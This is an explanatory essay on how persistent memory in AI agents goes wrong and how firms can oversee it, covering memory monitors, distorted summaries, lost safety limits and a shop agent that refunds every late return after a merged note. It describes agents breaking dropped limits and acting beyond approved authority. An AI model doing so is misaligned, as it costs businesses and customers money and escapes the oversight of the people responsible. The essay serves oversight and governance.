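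A memory store in Claude Managed Agents can hold 10,000 memories. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 83 hours to read them all, while the agents kept adding more. Software can help by checking only the memories the agent retrieves for each request. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this before the agent replies. It caught 97% of the memory-related failures in the medical test and 98% in the university test. But judging by its combined scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical test and about 60% in the university test were false alarms. A firm would need people to check the warnings, or would have to let the agent answer without its memory whenever the monitor gives one.

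Models also rewrite what they store, which can change its meaning. In another example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one email gives an employee's severance pay as £15,000 and another gives a colleague's as £25,000. A model condenses them into "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff." When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000. Nobody had decided on that figure, and a reviewer who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

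An agent can also lose information when it rewrites its memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that an agent that condenses a long history may drop safety limits it received at the start. A limit such as "never email the client directly" seems irrelevant to a summary until the agent is about to break it. Condensing can also give a chance event too much weight. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and then saves it as the standard procedure.

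The most serious difficulty is that people can't always predict a note's effect from its wording. A reviewer would probably have approved every bug-fixing strategy in the study by Shao and colleagues. In the password experiment, the workflow note stayed the same and only the harmless text around it grew, so a reviewer reading one entry at a time would not have found the problem, however carefully they read.

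A supervisor can instead test the agent with its memory attached, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. The supervisor runs a fixed set of requests on a copy of the memory store every month and after every background consolidation, then compares the results with those from an empty memory and from the previous copy. This is easy with written memory because software can copy a store in seconds.

The set of test requests has to be fairly large. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That is 1% for 300 tests but about 14% for 20. The tests also need to resemble the agent's actual work, and someone has to keep the results away from the agent so it doesn't store the answers.

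### The refund that became a rule

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days. In March, a customer sends back a lamp after 50 days because the courier lost the return parcel for three weeks. A manager approves the refund, and the customer gives the shop's AI agent five stars. The agent saves the note "Refunded a late return because of courier delay; customer very satisfied." In May, a background process merges this note with others about happy customers into "Refund late returns to keep customers satisfied." From June on, the agent refunds every late return.

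If 25 customers a week ask for refunds averaging 40 euros, the shop will have paid out 13,000 euros after 13 weeks. An accountant notices in September. By then the manager has forgotten the lamp, and each refund looks as if the agent was following its instructions.

The shop may start by blaming the model. *The Misattribution Gap* is named for this kind of error, in which a fault in memory (in the paper, a planted one) is mistaken for a fault in the model. Switching models wouldn't help, because the new one would read the same note and keep refunding everyone.

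The shop should answer for the result because it let the agent pay out money based on a note that nobody had approved, just as it should if it had let a new employee rewrite the returns policy. The developer of the memory software deserves some of the blame, because the software dropped the condition that made the refund reasonable. It would be unfair to blame the manager, who approved one refund for a good reason. The agent can't be held responsible in any useful sense, since it can't repay the money or lose its job. How a court would divide the loss is a separate question that depends on the contracts and the country.

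Someone in the shop has to be responsible for the agent's memory before anything goes wrong. In Pedada and colleagues' system, owners and stewards can change the shared instructions, while viewers can only use them. The shop could similarly let its agent record what happened but leave new rules to the person in charge of returns. A limit on how much the agent can refund without approval would also have kept the loss small, whatever was in the note.

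The mistake could also have cost customers money. Suppose that in March the manager refused a refund because of suspected fraud, and by June the note read "Refuse refunds for damaged lamps." The accountant would have no loss to notice, and a customer who was refused couldn't tell that the refusal came from someone else's case. To repay these customers, the shop would need a list of every session in which the agent read that note. It will have that list only if it chose a system that logs reads and kept the logs.
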